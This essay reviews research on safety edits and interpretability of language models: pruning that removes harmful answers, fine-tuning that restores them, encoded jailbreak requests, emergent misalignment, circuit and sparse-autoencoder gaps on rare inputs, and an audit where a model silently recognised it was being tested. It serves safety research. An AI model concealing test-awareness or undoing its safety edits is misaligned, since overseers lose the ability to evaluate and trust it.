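Orgad and colleagues conclude that an edited model loses the ability to produce harmful answers but largely keeps its understanding of harm. That conclusion depends on supplying the opening of an answer to get past new refusals. Without a supplied opening, the edited Qwen2.5-14B refused 99% of requests to explain why something was harmful, compared with 1% before the edit. Even with one, the edited Llama model labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. The retained understanding is of little practical value to a user who asks why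 bromide is dangerous and gets a refusal.

Factual knowledge was not separable in the same way. When the researchers tried to remove the weights behind TriviaQA answers, the ability to write harmful answers declined roughly in proportion. So it may be hard to find a small set of weights that holds a model's knowledge of bromide, either to protect that knowledge during compression or to check that it survived. But the experiment targeted factual recall in general, and a single fact might behave differently.

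The edit also left the model's knowledge in place. Further training on harmful examples largely restored harmful answers, although some had the right form but no useful content. Even training on harmless instructions weakened the edit's advantage in the largest model. After that training, the edited Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.153 for harmfulness and the unedited version 0.224. A developer who edits a model and later retrains it would need to test it again.

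Orgad and colleagues report that the weights they removed are necessary for much of the harmful behaviour but not sufficient for it, because keeping only those weights and zeroing the rest makes the model collapse. The full mechanism includes general language ability and other parts that ordinary tasks also use. Protecting only a small set of "safety weights" would likewise be insufficient to preserve refusals, since a refusal also depends on the parts that recognise the hazard and write the reply.

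Editing a model to prevent one failure may not prevent another. Training a model on narrow bad advice, such as risky financial tips, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Removing the weights behind harmful answers reduced this effect only occasionally. Orgad and colleagues reduced it much more by using the bad advice itself to identify a separate set of weights, then removing those before training.

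When the researchers disguised harmful requests by encoding them, 3.1% of the edited Qwen2.5-32B's replies still scored above 0.3 for harmfulness, down from 17.8% before the edit. The remaining failures are rare enough that a small test could miss them.

### Pruning as a safety repair

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* uses a similar idea to repair models. Its name comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that can perform the task on their own. The paper argues that safety-trained models still contain unsafe subnetworks, or "unsafe tickets", that may become active in rare but critical situations.

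The method first collects safe and unsafe replies from the model, groups similar ones together and keeps 32 examples of each type. Grouping should help an uncommon kind of unsafe reply get its own example, but only if the model produces that kind of reply during collection.

The method then calculates a version of the Wanda score on the replies, ignoring the prompts, and compares the two sets:

score = Wanda score on unsafe replies / (Wanda score on safe replies + a small constant).

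It prunes in steps, recalculating the scores each time, until it has removed at least 3% of the weights. That is thousands of times more than Orgad and colleagues removed. The table shows results for the version of the method that searches several pruning sequences at once, with usefulness scored out of ten.

| Model | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
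| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.8% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| LLaVA (images and text) | 17.1% → 2.0% | 17.0% → 26.3% | 7.88 → 6.45 |

Unsafe replies fell sharply in every model, but the edited Mistral-7B refused nearly half of the harmless requests, twice as many as before. Still, choosing the weights in steps worked much better than removing 3% uniformly in one pass, which left 11.2% of replies unsafe and cut usefulness to 2.70.

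The scoring formula may explain some of the damage. It divides one Wanda score by another, which almost cancels the weight's size and leaves the strength of its input on unsafe replies relative to safe ones. Weights that share an input within a component therefore get nearly the same score, even if some support a refusal and others support a harmful answer.

This could make a model lose a rare warning. Suppose several of the 32 unsafe replies discuss poisons and none of the safe ones do. Inputs that represent poisons would get very high scores, and the method might remove the weights applied to them. The model would then give fewer instructions for poisoning people, but it might also stop warning that bromide is toxic. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* reports that edited models could still recognise unsafe requests, which is somewhat reassuring, but its main tests don't check whether otherwise helpful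 answers omit warnings.

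## Do small circuits miss unusual inputs?

A reviewer who relies on a circuit could approve a model too readily if other parts of the model take over on unusual inputs. Most of the evidence on whether other parts do take over comes from tasks such as completing a sentence with the right name, which are far simpler than refusing a dangerous request.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

A language model should complete "Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a necklace to" with "John". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to a small set of attention heads, the parts that move information between words.

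To find a circuit like this, researchers fill a template with different names, places and objects to make hundreds of prompts. They also write corrupted prompts that no longer determine the answer, such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Paul gave a necklace to". They run the model on both, then rerun it on the original prompt with one connection's signal replaced by its signal from the corrupted run. If the output hardly changes, the task probably doesn't need that connection. ACDC, a widely used automated method, tests each connection in turn and removes it if replacing its signal changes the average output by less than a threshold.

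To score the finished circuit, researchers replace everything outside it at once. They compare the result with the full model's output, often by KL divergence, and average over the prompts.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe the search as an attempt to estimate an average. The importance of a connection e is

μₑ = average of S(e, x, x′) over prompts x and corrupted prompts x′,

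where S is the change in the output when only e carries its corrupted signal. In GPT-2 small, S varied widely between prompts for the same task. Small changes to the prompts or settings also produced very different circuits.

As in pruning, connections that matter only on rare prompts score low when their effects are averaged. If replacing a connection changes the KL by 2 on one prompt in 10,000 and has no effect on the others, its average effect is 0.0002. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five models with thresholds between 0.00025 and 0.0016, so ACDC would remove this connection from all five. They used 1,050 prompts per circuit, and a sample of that size, like a small calibration sample, would usually not include any prompt on which the connection matters.

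### Kisses and necklaces

Researchers can look for the prompts on which a circuit performs worst instead of relying on its average performance. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for three published circuits. One is the name circuit. Another, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, in a small four-layer model, predicts which parameter a Python function's description will cover next.

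For each task, the main test combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts, giving a million pairs. So a sentence about a necklace in a shop could get its replacement signals from a sentence about a drink in a garden. A matched test used the more similar pairs from earlier research, which in the name task have the same place and object.

| Task | Mean KL, any pair | Maximum KL, any pair | Mean KL, matched | Maximum KL, matched |
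|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Describing a function | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Six of the ten worst pairs for the name circuit involved a kiss or a necklace. Grouping all the pairs by object also showed especially poor results for these two, though some other objects and places did badly too. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts but become active when a sentence mentions something romantic. If they are right, a circuit for refusals might also leave out a part that responds only to mentions of an unusual poison.

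The ten worst pairs are weaker evidence for this than they seem. They contain only six different sentences, three of them about a basketball, and all four "kiss" pairs use the same sentence about Erica and Justin. The worst pair involves a basketball. The task has only eight possible objects, so about one prompt in eight mentions a kiss. Poor results on the "kiss" pairs therefore show a weakness on a common kind of prompt. This weakness can also be hidden by an average, but it is little evidence about rare prompts.

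The circuit for choosing a later year held up much better. Even in its ten worst pairs in the main test, its top completion matched the full model's. Its worst results came from prompts with a very late year, such as 1694, combined with a corrupted prompt ending in 01, which allows almost any completion.

### How much of the failure comes from mixing sentences?

Most of the name circuit's average error comes from mixing unrelated sentences, since the mean KL falls from 5.15 to 0.59 with matched pairs. If the full model were certain of the name, a KL of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave that name a probability of only 0.6%. In that case, the circuit was failing on the average pair, and the main test is little evidence about the tail in particular.

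In eight of the ten worst pairs, the circuit's first choice was "them", which is the natural continuation of a corrupted sentence with three different people in it ("Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to"). This is probably because the parts outside the circuit were still supplying the answer to the corrupted sentence.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixing on the ground that, in the published account, the circuit identifies the name without using the place or the object. Replacing information about either should then do no harm. This is a reasonable test of that account, and the circuit failed it. But the original prompts were all ordinary, so it isn't a test of unusual inputs.

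The size of the mixed scores is also doubtful. In two of the ten worst pairs, the circuit's most likely token was still the right name. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its most likely token always has a probability of at least 1/50,257. If the full model gives the same name a probability near 1, the KL can't be much above 10.8. The scores given for these pairs are 13.50 and 13.35, so the scores and the listed outputs can't both be right.

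The matched test is better evidence about the tail. If we again treat the full model as certain, the circuit gave the right name a probability of about 66% on the median pair and less than about 8% on the worst 1% of pairs. In all ten of the worst matched pairs listed, the circuit named the giver instead of the recipient, as in "Jacob gave a necklace to Jacob". Seven of the ten mention a kiss or a necklace, and this time every sentence is different, so the pattern also holds in this fairer test. Chance may have contributed to some of the errors, because the corrupted sentence happens to share a name with the original in four of the ten pairs.

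The same circuit looks excellent by a cruder measure, how often it gives the same answer as GPT-2. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two agreed in 99% of trials on new prompts. The study used 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals each, so the circuit and GPT-2 disagreed in only three trials, too few to show what kind of prompt leads to disagreement.

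### Does the score measure the circuit or the test?

Researchers can replace the signals outside a circuit with zeros (zero ablation), with averages over many prompts (mean ablation) or with signals from another prompt (resampling). They can replace the whole output of a component or only particular connections, and they can do so at every word or only at some. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much these choices matter. For the name task, they scored the circuit by

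100 × (circuit's lead for the right name) / (full model's lead for the right name),

where the lead is the raw score of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The name circuit originally scored 87%. Replacing connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially, while resampling tended to lower it, as did replacing signals at every word. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below zero.

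The score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after comparing the circuit with the full model. Suppose the model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the leads first gives a score of 100%, because both averages are 2.5, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

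This kind of cancellation affects the real circuit too. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommend reporting worst cases as well as averages.

There may be no neutral way to choose the replacement. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer built from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of the transformer's connections carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling replaces the signal with an identical one and the connection seems unnecessary. When zero ablation removes the signal instead, the connection turns out to be essential.

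Resampling therefore finds only the parts whose signals vary between the sampled prompts. If a part of a chatbot detects poisons and is inactive on every prompt in the sample, replacing its signal with the one from another sampled prompt changes nothing. The part will never appear in the circuit, however many more prompts the researchers collect that leave it inactive.

A lenient test can also make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a small set of connections in the model Pythia-1.4b. Using only these connections, the model gave the right answer 12% of the time. Accuracy rose to about 97% when the test also kept every other outgoing connection from the same components, as many published evaluations do.

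The worse of two circuits can also get the better score. Geng and colleagues compared circuits of equal size from four automated discovery methods. They checked whether the circuit with the better average KL on one set of prompts also gave the same answers as the full model more often on another set. (For the task of choosing a later year, they counted valid answers instead.) With resampling, on four tasks in ordinary language models, the circuit with the better KL did worse on the second set in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

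The average loss from following the score in these cases was about one or two percentage points. With 100 test prompts, that is one or two prompts, so some of the misranking is probably sampling noise. Zero ablation did much worse in one group, the circuits from a method called Edge-SP, where it misranked 42.9% of pairs with an average loss of 11.75 points. But Geng and colleagues always used resampling to decide which circuit was better, so these figures partly reflect the difference between zero ablation and resampling as ways of disturbing the model.

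They attribute the misranking to the replacement of signals outside the circuit, which also changes what the circuit's own parts receive. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's original signals, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them. They tried up to 50 random sets of signals per pair, so some corrections could be due to chance, though a set counted only if it also worked on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough.

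Both measures compared here are averages, so a circuit that fails only when a sentence mentions a kiss could score well on both.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

The tests described so far varied the replacement signals more than the prompts. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested simplified models on kinds of input absent from the original models' training data. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. Then they simplified the signals that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to. One method, singular value decomposition (SVD), kept only the directions in which the signals varied most.

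On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original, even when SVD kept only four dimensions. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original got about 75% right. A simplified model with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original usually succeeded.

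Another simplification, which made the model attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on everything except deep nesting, where it did slightly better. This may be the more dangerous error for a safety reviewer, because the simplified model would lead them to expect success on inputs where the original fails.

The pattern was less uniform in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. After SVD, agreement with the original was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. In the most extreme case, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages, counting only predictions the original got right.

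Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. The data used for the simplification may not contain the relevant features, in which case adding unfamiliar examples could help. Or the data may contain them, but the model may represent them too weakly for them to survive simplification, perhaps because they were rare in training. SVD keeps the components that contribute most to the total signal, so it discounts rare features much as some pruning scores do. Friedman and colleagues compare their results with those of Hooker and colleagues, whose pruned classifiers did worst on images that were already difficult.

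These experiments show that a simplification can match a model on familiar inputs and misrepresent it on new ones. But a new programming language is absent from the training data rather than rare in it, so the experiments don't show how well a simplification would match the model on inputs that appeared in that data a few times.

### Do rare words need a circuit of their own?

Bayat Makou and colleagues directly tested whether small circuits miss rare inputs, and their main result suggests that the circuits don't. In their copying task, the model reads five words, a sixth, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. The task is the same whatever the words are, so the researchers could vary how common the words were without changing anything else.

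They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. They extracted 75 circuits, one for each of three samples per condition in five Pythia models.

In Pythia-1.4b, most of the difference between circuits from different frequency bands came from the particular sample of words. Two such circuits had 37% of their combined connections in common, only slightly less than the 39% for two circuits from the same band.

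The researchers then looked at which connections the task needed. Connections found in all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest share in the largest model. In the four larger models, adding the connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. Connections found in only one condition were hardly specialised in these four models, improving accuracy on the other conditions 93–97% as much as on their own.

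These results suggest that the models copy rare and common words by the same mechanism. The methods could have detected separate mechanisms if there had been any. When the researchers trained small transformers to follow different rules after different cues, they found different circuits using the same analysis.

A circuit found on common words may fail on rare ones, even when the model uses the same mechanism for both. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on the two rarer bands, while circuits from the rarer bands scored 92.1% on the common ones. The full model scored at least 92.9% on every band. A researcher who studied only common words would therefore have a circuit that fails on many rare-word prompts the full model handles.

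Bayat Makou and colleagues think this happened because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. On a second task, making verbs agree with their subjects, the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and circuits from common words transferred better than circuits from rare words in four of the five models. The failure may therefore come from removing too many routes through a shared mechanism. Researchers could reduce this problem by extracting several circuits and keeping the connections that most of them contain.

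The words were also only moderately rare. Each of the four bands covers about a 3.5-fold range of frequency, so together they cover about a 150-fold range. The main analysis left out the rarest band, which had only 97 suitable words. Copying a rare word is still an ordinary task, and a general copying mechanism can't supply the specific knowledge needed to recognise that bromide is poisonous.

The circuits also consist of connections between whole components, so they can't show whether different neurons within a component handle rare words. They therefore don't contradict Liu's finding that GPT-2 XL and Pythia use extra neurons to predict rarer tokens.

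### Explaining and overlooking exceptions

People who interpret a circuit may add their own errors. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite psychological research for the claim that explaining makes learners overlook exceptions. The original experiments, in Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder's *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), support a narrower claim.

In the first, 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two groups, "Dax" and "Kez". One group was mostly for cold climates and the other mostly for warm ones. Each vehicle also had its own colour, so participants could get every answer right by memorising colours. After each answer, half of the participants explained why the vehicle might belong to its group. The others said aloud whatever they were thinking.

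The climate rule worked for all ten vehicles for some participants, but had two exceptions for others. When there were exceptions, 52% of those who explained failed to sort all ten correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the rule always worked, the explainers were slightly faster, though the difference could be due to chance. They learned more about climate and less about the colours of individual vehicles.

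The second experiment asked 164 people to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Explaining made no significant difference when age and personality predicted the answer perfectly. When those patterns had exceptions, people who explained made more errors than people who expected to explain later. The increase in errors was statistically significant for the exceptions but not for the other individuals, though the difference between the two increases narrowly missed significance.

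So looking for an explanation can make people keep believing in a pattern after they have seen it fail. An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake with a circuit that works on most prompts. The romantic explanation for the name circuit's failures may be an example, because it rests mainly on two words. "Ring" is at least as romantic as "necklace", but it appears in only one of the 20 worst pairs listed across the two tests.

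But the participants were students and others at a university learning from ten examples, a fifth of which were exceptions. A researcher's sample usually contains no examples of a rare hazard, so there are none to overlook. Williams and colleagues also point out that explaining often helps people learn, and that trying to explain an exception sometimes leads them to a better rule.

### When a small circuit predicts the exceptions

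The best example of a short explanation that did predict how a model would handle unusual inputs comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes its role easier to trace.

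They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To isolate a circuit, they trained an on/off switch for every node (a neuron or one of the channels that carry signals between layers) to keep the answers accurate and the circuit small. They fixed each switched-off node at its average value over the training data. For each task, they kept the smallest circuit that reached an average loss of 0.15.

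At any given loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues used this account to predict two failures:

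- Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average, so the model closes a simple list with two brackets.
- A very long nested list should dilute the average, so the model closes it with only one.

Both predictions were right for the complete model as well as the circuit. Long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability.

This is good evidence that an explanation short enough to use can anticipate some edge cases. But the account predicted failures in the mechanism the researchers had found. It couldn't have predicted what happens when an unusual input activates another part of the model. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified circuit uses only four. The others might matter on different inputs.

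The target of 0.15 leaves room for such cases. Here the loss on a prompt is −log p, where p is the probability of the right answer, so a circuit that gave every right answer a probability of 86% would reach the target. So would one that gave the right answer a probability of 92% on 99 prompts in 100 and only 0.1% on the remaining one:

0.99 × 0.083 + 0.01 × 6.9 ≈ 0.15.

The average loss doesn't show which of these circuits the researchers have found. Gao and colleagues can make their circuits as accurate as they like by adding connections, but a circuit with a lower average loss could still fail completely on a smaller share of prompts. A developer could instead require a minimum probability on every prompt, or at least on every prompt that involves a hazard, though this would cover only the hazards in the sample.

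This approach also may not extend to the behaviour that matters most for safety. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits in detail for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. They suggest training a sparse model to imitate a larger one on a single important behaviour, such as refusal. The resulting circuit would depend on which requests they included, so it would cover an unusual hazard only if those requests did.

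## Do feature dictionaries leave out rare concepts?

Researchers must choose a task before they can find a circuit, so they are unlikely to find one for a hazard that nobody has thought of. A feature dictionary might reveal such a hazard, because researchers don't choose its concepts in advance. They train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activity over ordinary text, then examine the features it has learned. One of these could represent bromide poisoning, but training only weakly favours learning a feature for anything so rare.

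### What the training rewards

Let x be the list of numbers that makes up a model's activity at one token. A sparse autoencoder approximates x as a sum of a few directions from its dictionary:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M.

Each feature has a direction dᵢ and an activity fᵢ, which is zero for nearly all features at any given token, and b is a constant. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, give the training loss for each token as

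L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on every active feature, scaled by λ. Training lowers the average of L over all tokens.

Suppose a concept adds activity of size a, in a direction of its own, wherever it occurs. If the dictionary has no feature for it, the error on each of those tokens is a². If it has one, the best setting is f = a − λ/2, and the error and penalty together come to λa − λ²/4. The feature therefore saves (a − λ/2)² on each token where the concept occurs. If that is a share p of all tokens, the average loss falls by

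p(a − λ/2)².

With a = 10 and λ = 2, the saving is 81 per token. For a concept present in one token per million, the average saving is 0.000081. An extra feature that reduced the loss by 0.01 on 1% of tokens would save more, 0.0001. A dictionary with room for only one of them would therefore reduce its loss more by drawing a slightly finer distinction between common things than by representing the rare concept. Because the saving is proportional to p, rare features get less weight here in the same way as they do in pruning by averaged gradients.

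Real dictionaries seem to follow this pattern. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied which cities, foods, animals and chemical elements had features. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that a concept's frequency predicted whether a dictionary learned it. Muhamed and colleagues add that Templeton's team found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. Templeton's team estimated that a dictionary might need a billion features to capture a concept that appears once per billion tokens.

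Some hazards get their own feature. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) list example features from published dictionaries, including "Dangers of Bleach and Ammonia". It probably helped that people write about that danger often, much more than they write about the danger of replacing table salt with bromide.

### Dictionaries for a narrow domain

One remedy is to train the dictionary on text where the rare concept is common. If selecting the text makes a concept 1,000 times more frequent, the saving in the example rises from 0.000081 to 0.081. Muhamed and colleagues start with a small sample from the domain, retrieve similar passages from a large collection of web text, and continue training a general dictionary on those passages.

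For physics, they expanded a sample from 9,200 to 13.9 million tokens. They counted a word from physics papers as covered if it was among the ten words that at least one feature promoted most strongly. The specialised dictionary covered many more of the rare words than a dictionary given extra training on general text. This test is fairly indirect because a feature can promote a word without tracking the concept behind it.

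They also tried changing the average itself. For N examples with losses L₁ to L_N, the *tilted* loss is

(1/t) × log[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N))/N].

When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. If 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 5, the average is 1.004, but the tilted loss with t = 10 is 4.31, almost entirely because of the one bad token. In a very small language model, tilting reduced the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. Tilting could also waste features on corrupted text, since the worst-reconstructed tokens aren't necessarily important.

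In the main practical test, Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier relied mostly on gender. They removed the features that carried gender and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. Before the removal, this worst-group accuracy was 24.4%.

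| Dictionary | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, starting from the cut dictionary | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Specialising raised accuracy by 12.5 points, but by only half a point after the classifier was retrained. The gain was large and lasting only when the general dictionary was missing many features. This supports using the method to fill gaps, but the concepts tested, gender and nursing, are not rare. The method also needs examples from the right domain, so a developer would have to decide that household chemicals, for example, were worth checking before building a dictionary for them.

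### The part that no feature explains

Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" more broadly than Muhamed and colleagues do, to mean everything the dictionary fails to reconstruct (x − x̂), whether or not it comes from a rare concept. They measured this remainder for dictionaries of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 tokens.

The remainder was surprisingly regular. A weighted sum of the numbers in x predicted most of the variation in its size, over 90% according to the paper's summary and between 70% and 95% across the individual dictionaries. A similar linear formula predicted about half of the remainder itself, though this ranged from 15% to 72%. Larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

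The part that no linear formula could predict stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features per token stayed the same. It also seemed to contain fewer features that had not yet been learned. So a dictionary may be incomplete partly because it lacks features and partly because some of the model's activity doesn't break down into features of this kind. A larger dictionary would help only with the first problem.

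A reviewer could use this regularity to find the tokens a dictionary explains badly, but not to identify which concept is missing. It also describes ordinary text, where a concept that occurs once per million tokens has a 78% chance of being absent from a sample of 247,000 tokens.

A good average score doesn't rule out large gaps either. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a dictionary might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and running the model on the dictionary's reconstruction might still raise its prediction loss by only a small fraction of a unit. He estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time into a single layer made a model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth of the computation.

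More recently, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested dictionaries on artificial activity generated from a known set of features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. They may recover a larger or smaller share of a real model's features, but nobody has a list of those to check against.

### Features that miss exceptions

A dictionary can also contain the right feature, but that feature may not fire on every input where it should. Chanin and colleagues named this problem *feature absorption* in *A Is for Absorption* (2024). They found a feature that seemed to fire on words beginning with S but did not fire on "short". Another feature, specific to "short", fired instead and also carried the information about the first letter.

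The sparsity penalty encourages a feature for a specific word to absorb a more general feature. Suppose "short" adds one unit of activity in an "S" direction and one unit in a "short" direction, at right angles to each other. If the penalty is λ per unit of feature activity, two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing diagonally between the two directions reconstructs the same activity with a value of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. The "S" feature then only needs to fire on the other words that start with S.

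A feature for poisons could have the same kind of gap. It might fire on arsenic and cyanide but not on bromide, because a separate bromide feature had absorbed the information that bromide is poisonous. A reviewer watching the poison feature would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the danger. However, absorption requires the exception to have its own feature or share one with something similar, so the rarest hazards are more likely to have no feature at all.

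Newer designs have reduced the problem. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that one of them, the Matryoshka autoencoder, seemed to reduce absorption substantially with a fairly small change to the loss.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, tested whether feature dictionaries were useful for a task that mattered in its own right, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. The simple baseline was a *linear probe*, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the model's activity with a threshold.

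They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other collections, including jailbreaks absent from the training data. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question. They scored each method by how often it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one, with 1 as a perfect score.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. The best single feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features fitted the training data well but was clearly worse on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely than a probe to pick up accidental patterns.

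They also trained a probe on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activity. This lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on the new prompts. A developer who checked the reconstruction only on familiar prompts would have seen almost no loss. Friedman and colleagues' simplified models showed a similar pattern.

Continuing to train the dictionary on chat data closed about half of the gap to the linear probe. Adding the harmful and harmless prompts themselves to that data made no significant difference. This is some evidence that more text from the right domain is not enough to fix a dictionary.

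Harmful requests were common in this data, so rarity alone can't explain the result. Smith and colleagues suggest that the dictionary may lack some relevant directions, but also that "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts that no short list of features captures.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing rarity. According to Peng and colleagues, the experiment used 113 classification tasks, some of them made harder by wrong labels, very few examples or one class being much rarer than the other. A classifier using dictionary features did not beat one using the model's own activity in any of these settings. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful a dictionary is for such tasks.

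### Looking for something nobody has named

Peng and colleagues reply that most of the negative results come from using dictionaries for detection, when they are better suited to discovery. In a detection task, the researcher already knows the concept and can collect examples of it, so a probe is a natural choice. A linear probe can't be trained in a discovery task, because the researcher hasn't yet identified the concept. For example, someone who wants to know what makes people click on news headlines could use a dictionary to get thousands of candidate concepts to check.

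In the DeepMind experiment, for example, Smith and colleagues looked at which features best separated their harmful and harmless prompts, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well without detecting harm. They fixed the data before the main comparison, so the winning probe had also benefited from the dictionary. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal similar flaws.

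The reply is convincing for concepts that are common in the data but haven't occurred to the researcher. It helps less with rare ones, because a dictionary can only suggest concepts that it has features for, and a feature for bromide would do little to reduce the training loss. Ranking features by how well they predict an outcome across a whole dataset would also give rare concepts less weight.

### The retreat from complete explanation

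Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, but this proved difficult. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's focus had moved to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't write down and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

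With these decisions, two of the best-known teams working on the problem no longer make a complete explanation their main goal, though this doesn't prove that one is impossible. A safety case that depended on a full list of a model's features would need a method that nobody has yet developed.

Some newer tools don't use a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe a model's activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases where the model recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. A description could mention bromide without needing a dictionary feature for it. But the training still rewards good reconstruction on average,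 so omitting a rare detail would be penalised only slightly, and it doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. Lindsey says that tools of this kind aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

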